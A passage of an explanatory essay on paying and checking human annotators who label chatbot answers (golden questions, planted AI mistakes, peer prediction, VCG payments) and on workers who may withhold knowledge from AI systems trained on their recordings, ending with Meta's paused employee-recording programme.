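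Scale and its clients could investigate this better than anyone else, because Scale had lists of contractors it suspected. A client could train one model with those contractors' work and another without it, then compare their errors. Neither Scale nor Google has published such a comparison, so we can only suspect that any particular fault in a Google model came from the spam.

The causes of bad labels are just as hard to separate. Workers who sell accounts or paste in gibberish for money are clearly acting out of self-interest, but much of what Google's raters describe is not clearly self-interested. Under the 2023 guidelines, raters did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In one example, they were to treat the wrong year for a Michael Jackson film as a minor mistake, so a rater who let such errors pass was following instructions. Late in 2024, Google told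 contractors to stop skipping prompts for lack of expertise and instead rate the parts they understood, with a note about the rest. In the union's survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. More time or better pay would not supply the missing expertise a writer needs to check, for example, a chemotherapy regimen.

The effects of low pay can look like those of any of these causes. More than half of the workers surveyed had another job, and a person who rates answers after a full day's work elsewhere will make tired mistakes that resemble careless ones. A vendor could test for haste by giving the same annotators the same kind of task with 5 minutes and with 15, at the same hourly wage. If errors disappear with more time, they came from haste, though the test wouldn't show who was to blame for it. Any that remain point to missing knowledge,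 bad instructions or a preference the annotator really holds. To find out whether an annotator rushes by choice, the vendor would have to keep the longer limit and change only the pay, from a fixed sum per task to an hourly wage.

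## Checking and paying annotators

A vendor that gives annotators more time or better pay still has to find out whether their labels improve. This is hard with comparisons between chatbot answers, because careful people disagree about them. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues assume, as described earlier, that an annotator labels a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a share p of careful people prefer answer A, then

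share of labels for A = η × p + (1 − η) × ½

Suppose 90% of people prefer A, 60% of the labels are careful, and the rest are random. A is then chosen in 74% of the labels (0.54 + 0.20), and its advantage under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 2.2 to 1.05.

Random labels weaken the strongest preferences most. If 60% of labels are careful and the rest are random, even an answer that everybody prefers wins only 80% of its comparisons, so its learned advantage can't exceed 1.39 in log-odds. A reward model trained on these labels will score a dangerous answer that everyone rejects only moderately lower than a good one.

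The company can't tell from the labels alone how careful the annotators were. Fully careful annotators would produce the same 74% if 74% of people preferred A, and so would annotators who are careful 48% of the time if everyone preferred A. To tell these cases apart, the company needs a second label on some items.

### An expert's label or the annotator's own

The second label can come from an expert, or from the same annotator, who sees some items twice without being told. Liu and colleagues show that the chance of a match has the same form either way:

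chance that the two labels agree = (1 + c × η) / 2

The number c measures how much each check reveals about care. When the check is a comparison with an expert who would choose A with probability q, c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½) over the items. For repeated items, c is 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that a careful annotator guesses the second time. The table gives c for pairs on which the annotators and the expert favor the same option equally strongly, and for repeated items with δ at 10%.

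| Check | Always careful | Careful 60% of the time | Never careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear pairs (90% prefer A) | 82% | 69% | 50% |
| Expert, close pairs (60% prefer A) | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Same annotator, item repeated | 95% | 77% | 50% |

On close pairs, an expert can barely distinguish a diligent annotator from one who answers at random. The smallest achievable error in estimating η is proportional to 1/(c√n) for n checks, so the number of checks needed grows with 1/c². In this example, an expert needs to check about 250 times as many close pairs as clear ones. Repeating items takes fewer checks than using an expert whenever 1 − δ is larger than the expert's c. Using an expert takes fewer when the pairs are clear and careful annotators often change their minds.

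Real comparisons are often close. Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of expert checks needed to tell good annotators from mediocre ones in four preference datasets. Three of the four required between 100 and 500 checks per annotator, even with a hypothetical expert who knew the exact share of people who preferred each answer. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week, the expert has to redo a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues note that a company that can afford this could have the experts label the data instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

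Repeated items are cheaper, but the formula for them assumes that careless labels are coin flips. The hurried annotator in the previous section, who always picks the longer answer, gives the same label both times and so scores higher on self-agreement than a careful annotator. An expert would catch some of these labels, because the longer answer is sometimes clearly wrong. Repetition therefore works best against random clicking, which does less harm than a consistent shortcut. An annotator who recognises a repeated item can also copy the earlier label from memory.

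*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a check for people who label answers while using a chatbot, unvetted by any vendor. Two models, one known to be better than the other, answer the same prompt, and a user who tends to prefer the better model's answers counts as a more reliable judge. No expert has to review the answers, but the check assumes that the model the company considers better is also better for that user.

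### Bonuses and proportional pay

The company must then turn the pass rate into pay. The annotator chooses η by weighing money against effort, and the company sees only the results of n checks. If care raises the pass rate only slightly, pay must rise steeply with the pass rate to make care worthwhile. Suppose that being careful on 95% of items instead of 60% takes extra effort that an annotator values at $3 a day. With the repeated items in the table, the extra care raises the expected pass rate by about 16 percentage points, so the difference in daily pay between passing every check and passing none must be at least $19. With an expert who checks close pairs, the pass rate rises by 0.7 percentage points, so the difference must be about $430.

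If annotators cared only about their average pay, a steep enough scale would work with a single check. But most people dislike having their income depend on luck, and a company has to pay them extra to accept the risk. Additional checks reduce the role of luck. Liu and colleagues asked how quickly they bring the company close to an ideal in which it can see η directly, and compared two kinds of contract:

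- A binary contract pays a base salary, plus a bonus if the annotator passes the assessment, for example by passing at least 80 of 100 checks.
- A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed.

The company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n with linear pay and 1/√(n log n) with a bonus. Liu and colleagues proved that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about 25% of its size under linear pay and 44% under a bonus. These results are for large n and don't establish which contract is cheaper for a company that makes ten checks.

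In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give further reasons for linear pay. The best possible contract is often opaque and sensitive to small errors in the principal's beliefs, and it may even pay less for a better result. In their example with three actions, the best contract earns the principal 3.5 and the best linear one earns 3. They also describe a theorem by Carroll that, under broad assumptions, a linear contract gives the best worst-case guarantee to a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions.

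The theorem is relevant to annotation because workers know shortcuts that the company has never thought of. But it assumes that the agent receives a share of what the principal actually gains, while an annotator's pay depends on passed checks. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a shortcut that passes the checks without improving the labels.

### Why more checks help less than expected

If an annotator's quality is a fixed distance above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck falls exponentially with the number of checks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* explains that this doesn't hold when a bonus depends on the test, because the annotator then chooses their quality with the test in mind.

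When the company makes few checks, a sensible annotator aims well above the pass mark to be safe. As the company adds checks, luck matters less, so the annotator can reduce this safety margin almost as fast as the test improves and still expect the bonus.

A worked example applies the paper's formula to people who write answers. Each answer's quality score varies around the writer's chosen level with a standard deviation of 1, and the bonus is worth as much to the writer as the effort of raising that level by one point. With 100 checked answers, the writer's best choice is to aim 0.17 above the pass mark, which misses the bonus 4.8% of the time. With 400, the best choice is to aim 0.10 above the mark, which misses the bonus 2.1% of the time. Keeping the 0.17 margin would reduce that to 0.04%.

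Liu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Frick and colleagues, who let the agent choose among a few fixed levels of effort. The exponential rate returns in that setting because the agent can't reduce effort by a tiny amount. Real annotators can read slightly faster, so the slower rate seems more realistic. The same behaviour also benefits the company. The golden-question paper notes that a bonus keeps annotators near a standard the company has chosen, while linear pay gives the company less control over the standard they settle at.

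### Golden questions

Companies can also mix in golden questions, which are tasks with a known answer. The theory behind the bonus assumes that annotators treat these questions like all the others and that more care makes the expected answer more likely. The paper derives two criteria from these assumptions. A golden question should have a highly certain answer, because a wrong answer doesn't show carelessness if careful people disagree on the question. It should also look like an ordinary task, since otherwise annotators can be careful only on the questions that affect their pay.

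The paper uses an existing reward model to find such questions at scale. The model estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, and the company keeps the pairs with estimates closest to 0 or 1. Among the 10% of pairs it was most certain about, the model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of six preference datasets. The paper suggests that human experts then screen the selected pairs.

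In the experiment, 90 annotators recruited through Prolific each compared nine pairs of chatbot responses and chose the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions. Everyone received a base payment and could earn a bonus of half that amount by answering both golden questions correctly. For 45 annotators, the golden questions were ordinary pairs on which the reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction stating which response to select. Survey researchers often use such instructions as attention checks.

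| | Accuracy on the other seven, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better, as the second criterion predicts, but the evidence is weak. With seven questions each, one answer counts for 14 points, so both differences amount to less than one question per person. By a rough calculation, the 4-point gap between them has a standard error of at least 5 points, so it could be due to chance. Two golden questions are also very few, since a person flipping a coin passes both a quarter of the time. The paper recommends a few tens, or up to a hundred.

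The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because every participant could earn it. The paper suggests that golden questions influence behaviour, but its comparison measures only how well they identify people who were already doing good work. To measure that influence, the researchers would have needed a comparison group on flat pay. The seven other questions were unusually clear, since a reward model had rated each recorded preference as more than 90% likely. Accuracy on them is a reasonable measure of attention, but reveals little about how people handle close comparisons.

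The paper cites a 2018 study by Checco and colleagues showing that annotators can also identify golden questions by comparing notes. This is easier when a company gives everyone the same few golden questions.

### When the annotator has a good assistant

Some annotators paste their tasks into a chatbot, as the previous section described, and many companies now provide an AI suggestion in the labelling software and ask a person to correct it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, studied what this does to bonuses for accuracy. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and an annotator who puts in effort e notices the mistake with probability q(e). The final label is then correct with probability

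1 − p × (1 − q(e))

The annotator's effort matters only when the AI is wrong, so as the AI improves, the annotator can earn almost the whole bonus by accepting every suggestion.

In a version with invented prices, checking an item thoroughly costs the annotator 50 cents' worth of effort, and the cost of partial effort rises with its square. An annotator with effort e catches a share e of the AI's mistakes. To get half of the mistakes caught, a company that pays a fixed amount per correct label has to offer the following:

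| AI error rate | Pay per correct label | Average pay for accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.50 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.50 |

Yin and colleagues proved that the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p for every linear scheme of this kind. They credit the basic result to Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose "human-AI contracting paradox" is the subject of Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin and colleagues extended it to every payment rule based only on whether the final labels are correct, as long as more correct labels never reduce the pay. Their model covers random spot checks, golden questions and bonuses for agreeing with other annotators.

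For these general rules, however, the proved minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If annotators care only about average pay, the minimum triples as the AI's error rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a million. The theorem therefore rules out a fixed budget that works for every future AI, but not schemes that cost far less than those in the table.

Their remedy is to plant mistakes on a small, random share ρ of the tasks. On these tasks, the software shows a wrong suggestion whose correct answer the company knows, and the annotator earns a bonus for correcting it. The expected reward for effort then depends on ρ and the bonus, however good the AI is. With the same prices, a $10 bonus on 5% of the tasks is enough for annotators to catch half of all mistakes. Because they also catch half of the planted ones, the bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per task.

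Annotators must not be able to recognise a planted mistake without doing the work. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers in ways that resemble its natural errors, or reusing real errors that people corrected in the past. The reused errors include only those that somebody noticed, so annotators trained by bonuses for finding them may get better at finding familiar errors but not others.

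In tests on opinion-poll and protein data, the scheme reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% and 70%, respectively. But the annotators were simulated using assumed formulas for effort and cost. The savings show that the method works if people behave as the formulas assume, but the tests did not check whether they do.

The remedy also conflicts with the usual way of choosing golden questions. If a reward model is 99.99% certain about a question, a chatbot will probably answer it correctly, so an annotator who pastes everything into a chatbot will pass. To catch that annotator, the company needs questions that it can answer and the chatbot can't. When the company doesn't control the chatbot, Yin and colleagues recommend looking for tasks on which it fails, and acknowledge that this may make the tasks less representative. As chatbots improve, such questions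 will become harder to find and take more expert time to write.

### Charging people for their influence

Golden questions and planted mistakes address laziness, but they do little about annotators who misreport their preferences to influence what the system learns. Some learning rules address this problem without payments. Economists' standard remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, developed between 1961 and 1973, which charges each participant for the loss their participation causes everyone else.

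In the earlier example of two annotators, the one who cared only about humour could lie to get an answer worth 0.75 to them instead of one worth 0.5. The lie makes the answer worth 0.5 less to the other annotator, so under VCG the humour lover has to pay 0.5 and keeps only 0.25. With honest labels, the humour lover pays nothing and keeps 0.5.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that payments of this kind can make honesty each annotator's best strategy in RLHF, whatever the other annotators do, while the system maximises total welfare. VCG is often too slow to compute, but the paper's version requires only ordinary optimisation.

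Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, worked out what happens when people can't state what an outcome is worth to them and can only compare options. Their method asks each person K comparisons, fits a Bradley-Terry model to the answers and calculates VCG payments from the fitted values. With high probability, the gain from lying is at most about

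constant × d / √K

where d is the number of features that determine a person's costs. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the possible gain. The method needs only d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, which it can ask repeatedly, so 15 pairs are enough for five features. It assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features, that the company knows how noisy people's choices are, and that people value outcomes in money. Landolt and colleagues tested it in a simulated electricity market, where households accept changes to their heating or laundry schedules in return for payment.

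Those households live with the result, but a contractor who will never use the chatbot has almost nothing to gain or lose from its behaviour, so VCG gives the contractor no reason to read carefully. For taxi drivers, VCG has the same gap as demonstrations with real consequences, because each driver would pay for harm to the other drivers but not for harm to the traveller, who isn't a participant.

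### Paying for agreement with peers

Peer prediction is a family of rules for paying people to answer questions without a known answer, based on how their reports relate to those of others. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the original 2005 version, which treats each report as a prediction of what a randomly chosen peer will report and pays according to how good that prediction is. To calculate the pay, the company must already know how likely each report is and how people's opinions are related.

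Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a rule for comparisons that doesn't need those numbers. One annotator compares answers A and B. A second compares B with another answer, C, and a third compares A with C. If the first annotator chose A, their pay rises if C beats B and falls if C beats A. If they chose B, it falls if C beats B and rises if C beats A. The idea is that a person who thinks A is better than B should expect C to be more likely to beat B than to beat A.

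Suppose everyone ranks the three answers correctly and A is better than B. The third answer is equally likely to come first, second or last. An honest annotator earns 2 units if it falls between A and B and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.67. A false label earns an average of −0.67, and a coin flip earns an average of zero. Chen and colleagues proved that an annotator earns the most by being honest if the others are honest. They also proved that annotators earn at least as much when all are honest as they would under any other strategy that everyone could stably adopt, although they would earn the same if they all reversed every label.

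Their proof assumes that annotators see noisy versions of the same underlying quality, and that an annotator knows nothing about a pair except which answer seems better. But real annotators can also see which answer is longer. If honest comparisons are right 80% of the time, honest annotators earn an average of 0.24 in the example. If they all pick the longer answer instead, their labels are perfectly consistent and they earn 0.67, so a rule that pays for agreement could reward a shared shortcut almost three times as well as honest work. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing data about sushi preferences and users of the music site Last.fm, and found that truthful reports earned more than false ones. But the people in those datasets weren't working for the payments, so they had no reason to look for a better-paid strategy.

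People paid through peer prediction may find false reports that earn more than honest ones. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers with no financial reason to tell the truth were more honest. The experiment used an early rule under which some false strategies paid better than honesty. Chen and colleagues' proof excludes this weakness within their model, but the experiment is still a warning because the workers found the weakness quickly without any explanation of the mathematics.

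Most peer-prediction rules make honesty the best strategy on average, but a company may use the scores to pay a bonus to everyone above some mark. An annotator may then prefer a false report that scores lower on average but clears the mark more often. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) call for a stricter standard, under which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as every other strategy. They found that no existing rule meets this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one for questions with two possible answers. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) argues that a proof of truthfulness is not enough to decide whether a rule suits a particular use.

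### Whose answers the checks reward

These schemes can make annotators more careful, but that helps the beneficiary only if the checks reward what the beneficiary needs. A company that earns money when people stay online might use golden questions that mark answers as correct when they prolong the conversation. An annotator who prefers the short, useful answer then fails the check and loses the bonus. Since the annotator can't tell which questions are golden, the safest course is to follow the company's preference on every item. The bonus is then itself a private incentive, like the taxi fare.

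Better monitoring makes this problem worse. On items where the company's answer key favours the answer that is worse for the user, users are better off with careless annotators. If annotators follow the key on 60% of these items and choose at random on the rest, the worse answer wins 80% of the comparisons, a log-odds advantage of 1.39. If a well-designed bonus raises the share to 95%, the worse answer wins 97.5%, and its advantage grows to 3.66.

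A defender of golden questions can reply that this example is extreme. Random clicking helps nobody, and the certainty criterion limits the answer key to questions on which almost everyone agrees, such as which of two answers explains how to hurt somebody. The company and the user seldom disagree on these questions. An annotator who learns to read them attentively will probably read the others attentively too, and can still judge those honestly. This seems right for most annotation work, and is a good reason to use golden questions against plain carelessness.

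The reply is weaker when a reward model chooses the questions. A model that has learned from hurried annotators to favor longer answers will be most confident about pairs in which the longer answer also looks better in other ways, and it may be confidently wrong about some short answers. Golden questions selected this way pay new annotators a bonus for repeating the earlier annotators' habits. People can screen out the obvious mistakes, provided they aren't under the same time pressure.

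Repeated items and peer prediction don't need an answer key, but the objection still applies to them. Both methods detect carelessness as a departure from a stable or shared pattern, so they can't detect self-interest that is stable and shared. A driver who always takes the profitable detour is consistent, and if most drivers do the same, they also agree with one another.

A better answer key would come from the beneficiaries. A navigation company could write golden questions from the choices of travellers who pay for their own trips, and a chatbot company could ask users a week later whether the advice had helped. A bonus for matching those answers would give annotators a reason to learn what the beneficiaries want. Such keys are expensive, and they are imperfect because users also like flattery and may not know whether advice was good. But a company could test how far to trust its own key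 without replacing it, by giving the same annotators both sets of golden questions and checking whether those who pass the company's set also pass the beneficiaries'.

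## Workers who expect the system to replace them

Golden questions and accuracy bonuses can show whether people do their work well, but they don't help with an employee who does it well and doesn't want a machine to learn how. A customer-support agent, for example, can settle a difficult complaint by phone instead of in the recorded chat. The customer is satisfied and the agent's figures look good, but the chat log contains nothing that would teach a model to handle similar complaints.

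An engineer might find a padded taxi trip in the data, but the support agent's records, though accurate, leave out the hardest part of the job. Testing may not reveal the gap either, because engineers often test a model on recordings from the same source. Suppose the agent handles 100 complaints, 10 of them difficult, and settles 8 of the difficult ones by phone, which leaves 92 recorded cases. A model that gets every easy case right and every difficult one wrong will score about 98% on the recorded cases, but 90% on all 100.

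Skilled workers have something to lose by teaching a machine. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that learned from successful agents' conversations and was rolled out to more than 5,000 support workers. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most. This benefited customers but made the best agents' skills less scarce. Many people also fear losing their jobs to generative AI. The average American worker sees a 20% chance of this happening within two years, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026).

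### What workers say they would hold back

For *Labor as Capital*, the economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li recruited 1,039 full-time American workers through Prolific in early 2025 and showed each of them one of two animated videos, about two minutes long. Both videos described AI systems that deal with customers, file expense reports and make slides. One also explained that such systems learn from recordings of employees at work, and that employers own these recordings and can keep using a worker's expertise after the worker leaves. The experiment therefore measures the effect of that whole message, not just of telling workers how the systems are trained.

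Afterwards, the researchers asked what the participants would be willing to give their employers.

| Unwilling to | Video without training data | Video with training data |
|---|---|---|
| Give a recorded demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Accept additional monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Share work-related messages from personal accounts | 18.2% | 23.9% |
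| Share work-related prompts from personal AI accounts | 17.9% | 24.0% |

Among the individual questions, only the difference for documentation is statistically significant at the 5% level. The average across the questions also rose significantly, from 12.8% to 17.2%. Even so, for each request, most people in both groups did not refuse.

Participants also said how they would react if their employer monitored them. After one video, 18.2% said they would use monitored channels less, compared with 22.9% after the video about training data. The share who said the quality of their work would fall was nearly the same, at 7.5% and 7.7%. We would expect this pattern from people who intend to keep doing the job well while leaving fewer records, though the difference in the use of monitored channels is not quite significant at the 5% level.

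All these answers are statements of intention, given minutes after participants watched a video. Participants risked nothing by telling a researcher they would refuse, whereas an employee who refuses a manager may lose their job. Other participants may not have wanted to admit that they would evade monitoring. Nobody observed them at work, so the survey can't show whether they withheld anything, how long the effect lasted, or whether a model trained on their records would be worse.

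In a March 2026 version of the paper, 971 Prolific users could earn a $10 bonus by letting the researchers have their past survey data, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Of those who had seen the video about training data, 41% turned the money down, compared with 25% of the others. Giving up real income is better evidence than a stated intention. But openly declining to sell survey answers is different from secretly keeping an employer's system from learning, because the buyer knows exactly what is missing after a refusal. In the 2025 draft, only 5% of the comparison group had refused a similar request that offered no payment. Refusal rates seem to depend heavily on how researchers put the question, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either percentage.

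Workers seem able to withhold information. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) cites a finding from the 2026 version that 91% of full-time American workers named at least one thing they could do to limit what their employer records. The most common methods were talking off the record and writing less detailed documentation. Workers who named a method may never use it.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales or management whether they would share material they had just produced. Each participant had completed a simulated task from their own field, explained their reasoning and discussed the case with two simulated coworkers. Software then condensed this material into a reusable guide. When the guide was for other professionals, 30 of 31 participants agreed to share at least some of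 their material, compared with 23 of 30 when it was for AI systems. Participants who agreed to AI reuse tended to hold back the conversations more than the finished work or the written reasoning.

The difference is seven refusals against one, so its size is very uncertain. Fear of replacement was only one of the reasons people gave. Others worried about sensitive information, or that a machine would apply their advice in the wrong context, and a promise of job security would not address those worries.

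### Why owning one's data may not help

Cullen, Li and Li also built a model of why a rational worker would withhold knowledge. One employer and several workers bargain over wages in each of two periods. What the workers reveal in the first period trains an AI system that the employer can use in the second, even in a position it leaves empty. The second-period wage is

wage = worker's bargaining share × (worker's output − AI's output)

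or zero if the AI produces more than the worker. Suppose a worker produces 100 and has a bargaining share of one half. Without AI, the wage is 50. If the AI can produce 40 in an empty position, the employer gains only 60 by hiring the worker, and the wage falls to 30. Workers who foresee this have a reason to reveal less in the first period.

In this model, workers who withhold knowledge also produce less, so the employer loses output immediately and gets a worse AI system later. If workers lose nothing by withholding knowledge and each contribution would improve the AI, they reveal nothing. The employer and the workers are then both worse off than if the technology did not exist. The employer would gain by promising not to train on its workers' data, provided they believed the promise.

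Whether a worker gains by hiding what they know also depends on their colleagues. Suppose the AI is only as good as the best worker it has learned from. Once one colleague has shown it everything, another gains nothing by hiding half of what they know. But if all the colleagues are hiding half, the first to reveal everything lowers everyone's future wage, including their own. A team could therefore settle into either revealing everything or hiding half. If it settles into hiding, recording more of its members won't recover the missing knowledge, just as hiring more annotators at the same rate of pay doesn't remove an incentive they all share.

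The most popular remedy in the survey was to let each worker decide whether an employer may train on their data, and at what price. Support for this was about 70% according to the draft's text but 64% in its chart, compared with 46% for letting workers decide and bargain as a group. Most participants would not take a pay cut to get a policy they liked.

The popular remedy can fail, as an invented example shows. Three equally skilled workers each produce 100, their bargaining share is one half, and the AI learns as much from any one worker's records as from all three workers' records. The table gives each worker's second-period wage if everyone has shared everything they know.

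| Who controls the data | AI produces 40 per position | AI produces 120 per position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody collects it, so there is no AI | 50 | 50 |
| The employer | 30 | 0 |
| Each worker individually | 30 | 0 |
| The workers collectively | 50 | 60 |

If one of the three workers refuses to sell, the employer loses nothing because it still has the other two workers' records. Each worker's data therefore give them no bargaining power, and each sale strengthens the employer's position against the others. If the workers bargain as a group, the employer has to share the value the AI adds, because it would have neither workers nor data if the talks failed. A worker whose records no colleague could replace would do better under individual ownership than these three do.

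The survey results weakly suggest the same competition. The researchers asked participants what they would charge to take a 100-minute survey that would be used to train an AI model of their answers. They reminded about half the participants that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high. Among people who had seen the video without training data, the average price was $37 with the reminder and $49 without it. In the other group, the average was about $42 with the reminder and $63 without it.

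In this model, individual ownership solves the learner's problem even when it leaves the workers worse off. Workers who own their data can't lose by revealing more, because doing so may raise the data's price and never lowers it. Either kind of ownership would therefore satisfy an engineer who cared only about complete records, but the choice between them determines who receives the gains. Collective ownership looks easier in the model than it would be in practice because Cullen, Li and Li leave out disputes within the group, though they acknowledge that an expert and a novice might disagree about how to split the money.

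Individual ownership also requires that the employer can remove one person's contribution. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that an employer can delete a worker's prompts or saved examples if it has kept track of who wrote them and where the copies are. Training, however, spreads a worker's contribution through the model's weights, leaving no separate item to delete. Retraining without that worker's data is expensive, and it is hard to verify that a model has "unlearned" something. Withdrawing a whole group's data may be simpler if the employer has put everything it learned from the group into an add-on module, which it can delete.

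The law gives workers little help with either arrangement. Kim and Leavitt (2026) point out in *Data Rights for Workers* that nearly all recent data-protection laws exclude workers. They argue that extending these laws to workers would achieve little, because the laws treat privacy as a matter for individual consumers.

### Shirking, cooperating and obstructing

Workers can withhold what they know without producing less, as the support agent's phone call shows. Gans and Landry built their model around this possibility. In it, a worker's job ends when an AI system has finished learning from them. The worker can shirk and produce nothing, cooperate by working in a way that lets the system learn, or obstruct by producing as much as a cooperating worker while keeping the system from learning.

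The starting point is a 1984 model by Shapiro and Stiglitz, in which an employer can't watch its workers all the time and deters shirking by threatening to fire them. The threat works only if the job is worth keeping, so the employer has to pay more than enough to compensate for the worker's effort. Economists call the advantage of having the job, added up over time, the worker's rent.

Consider an invented case. Effort costs a worker the equivalent of $1,000 a month, and the employer takes two months on average to catch and dismiss a shirker. A month of shirking therefore saves $1,000 but carries half a unit of dismissal risk, so the rent has to be at least $2,000. Now the employer starts training a system that will take ten months on average to learn the job. A worker who cooperates also risks losing the job, at a rate of a tenth a month, because the training may finish. A shirker avoids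 this risk, since the system learns nothing from someone who does nothing. Dismissal is therefore a weaker threat than before, and the employer has to make the job more valuable:

rent needed = monthly cost of effort / (monthly rate of catching shirkers − monthly rate of finishing training)

This comes to 1,000 / (0.5 − 0.1), or $2,500. The same reasoning gives the wages in the table, with future income discounted at 1% a month.

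| | Rent needed | Monthly wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $2,000 | $1,020 |
| Training takes 10 months | $2,500 | $1,275 |
| Training takes 4 months | $4,000 | $2,040 |
| Training takes 4 months, with a $2,000 bonus at the end | $2,000 | $1,020 |

A worker who trains an AI replacement is better off than if the AI did not exist, as long as the employer pays only wages and still wants to hire. This result depends on the wage rising enough to prevent shirking, so it does not apply to a worker whose employer starts recording them without a raise.

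Preventing obstruction is a separate problem. An obstructing worker produces as much as a cooperative one, so the employer can't detect obstruction from output. Suppose it takes eight months on average to catch and dismiss someone who obstructs. A worker then keeps the job longer by cooperating if training takes ten months, but longer by obstructing if it takes four, even at the higher wage. An employer that pays only wages therefore can't train the system faster than it can catch obstruction.

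The cost of wages can slow training further. In the example, cutting the training time from ten months to four raises the monthly wage from $1,275 to $2,040, and beyond some speed the extra pay exceeds the benefit of finishing sooner. Gans and Landry show that an employer may then deliberately train the AI more slowly than would be best for the employer and worker together. The employer might also create a job that pays more than the worker produces, because the worker is building a valuable system. Or it might find the higher wage too expensive and hire nobody, so the job disappears and the AI never learns it.

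In the model, employers set pay and training speed so that workers never obstruct. A workplace with complete records could therefore still have a serious incentive problem, because the employer has avoided obstruction by training slowly, and someone who looked only for missing data would not find the problem.

A bonus for completing the training ensures that the worker doesn't lose by finishing, provided it is at least as large as the rent the worker would have had without AI. The employer can then train at full speed and pay no more than the ordinary wage until training is complete. Unlike contracts that reward annotators for careful work, this bonus compensates workers for what they lose by teaching the system successfully.

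The worker has to believe the employer will pay the bonus. Gans and Landry note that an employer can save money by denying that one worker's cooperation completed the system. With many workers, such a denial would be hard to disprove, since nobody can reliably trace a model's abilities to one person. Paying the same bonus to a whole team would avoid that dispute, but each member could then leave the teaching to the others. The worker and employer also need to agree on when the system has learned the job. If they test it only on recorded cases, the support agent from the opening example could collect the bonus without revealing how to handle the difficult complaints.

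### Will wages rise or fall?

The two models predict opposite effects on wages, though Gans and Landry point out that both could occur in the same workplace. In *Labor as Capital*, AI that the employer owns lowers pay, because the worker and employer bargain after the system has learned. In Gans and Landry's model, the employer sets pay when it hires the worker, before the system has learned, and AI raises that pay. If both effects occurred, wages would rise while the system was learning and then fall for the workers who remained.

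Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, consider another sequence, in which workers can invest in training an AI copy of themselves. The copy may help them produce better work in their own style, or eventually replace them. Gans and Landry note that the worker in that model invests before the firm offers a contract. A worker who can bargain over a finished copy has more reason to make it good than a worker whose employer owns every recording.

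The disagreement about output matters more to an engineer, because a drop in productivity can reveal incomplete data only if workers who withhold knowledge also produce less. The methods that workers named most often in the 2026 survey fit better with unchanged output, since a conversation off the record can solve a problem as well as one on the record. Payroll and training records from the same company could test the predictions about both wages and output, but neither paper reports such a test.

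### Meta's recordings of its own employees

Gans and Landry begin their paper with a dispute at Meta. In April 2026, the company started installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta wanted to teach AI agents how people use computers, and promised not to use the recordings in performance reviews. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them. When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth said this was impossible on a work laptop. That same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce.

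Employees started a petition against the programme, which had more than 1,500 signatures by early June (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Meta then allowed employees to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or to request an exemption. On 22 June it paused the whole programme because people throughout the company could see sensitive data (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*).

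The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then, more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition. Meta said that it had not permanently cancelled the programme and that participation would be optional if it returned.

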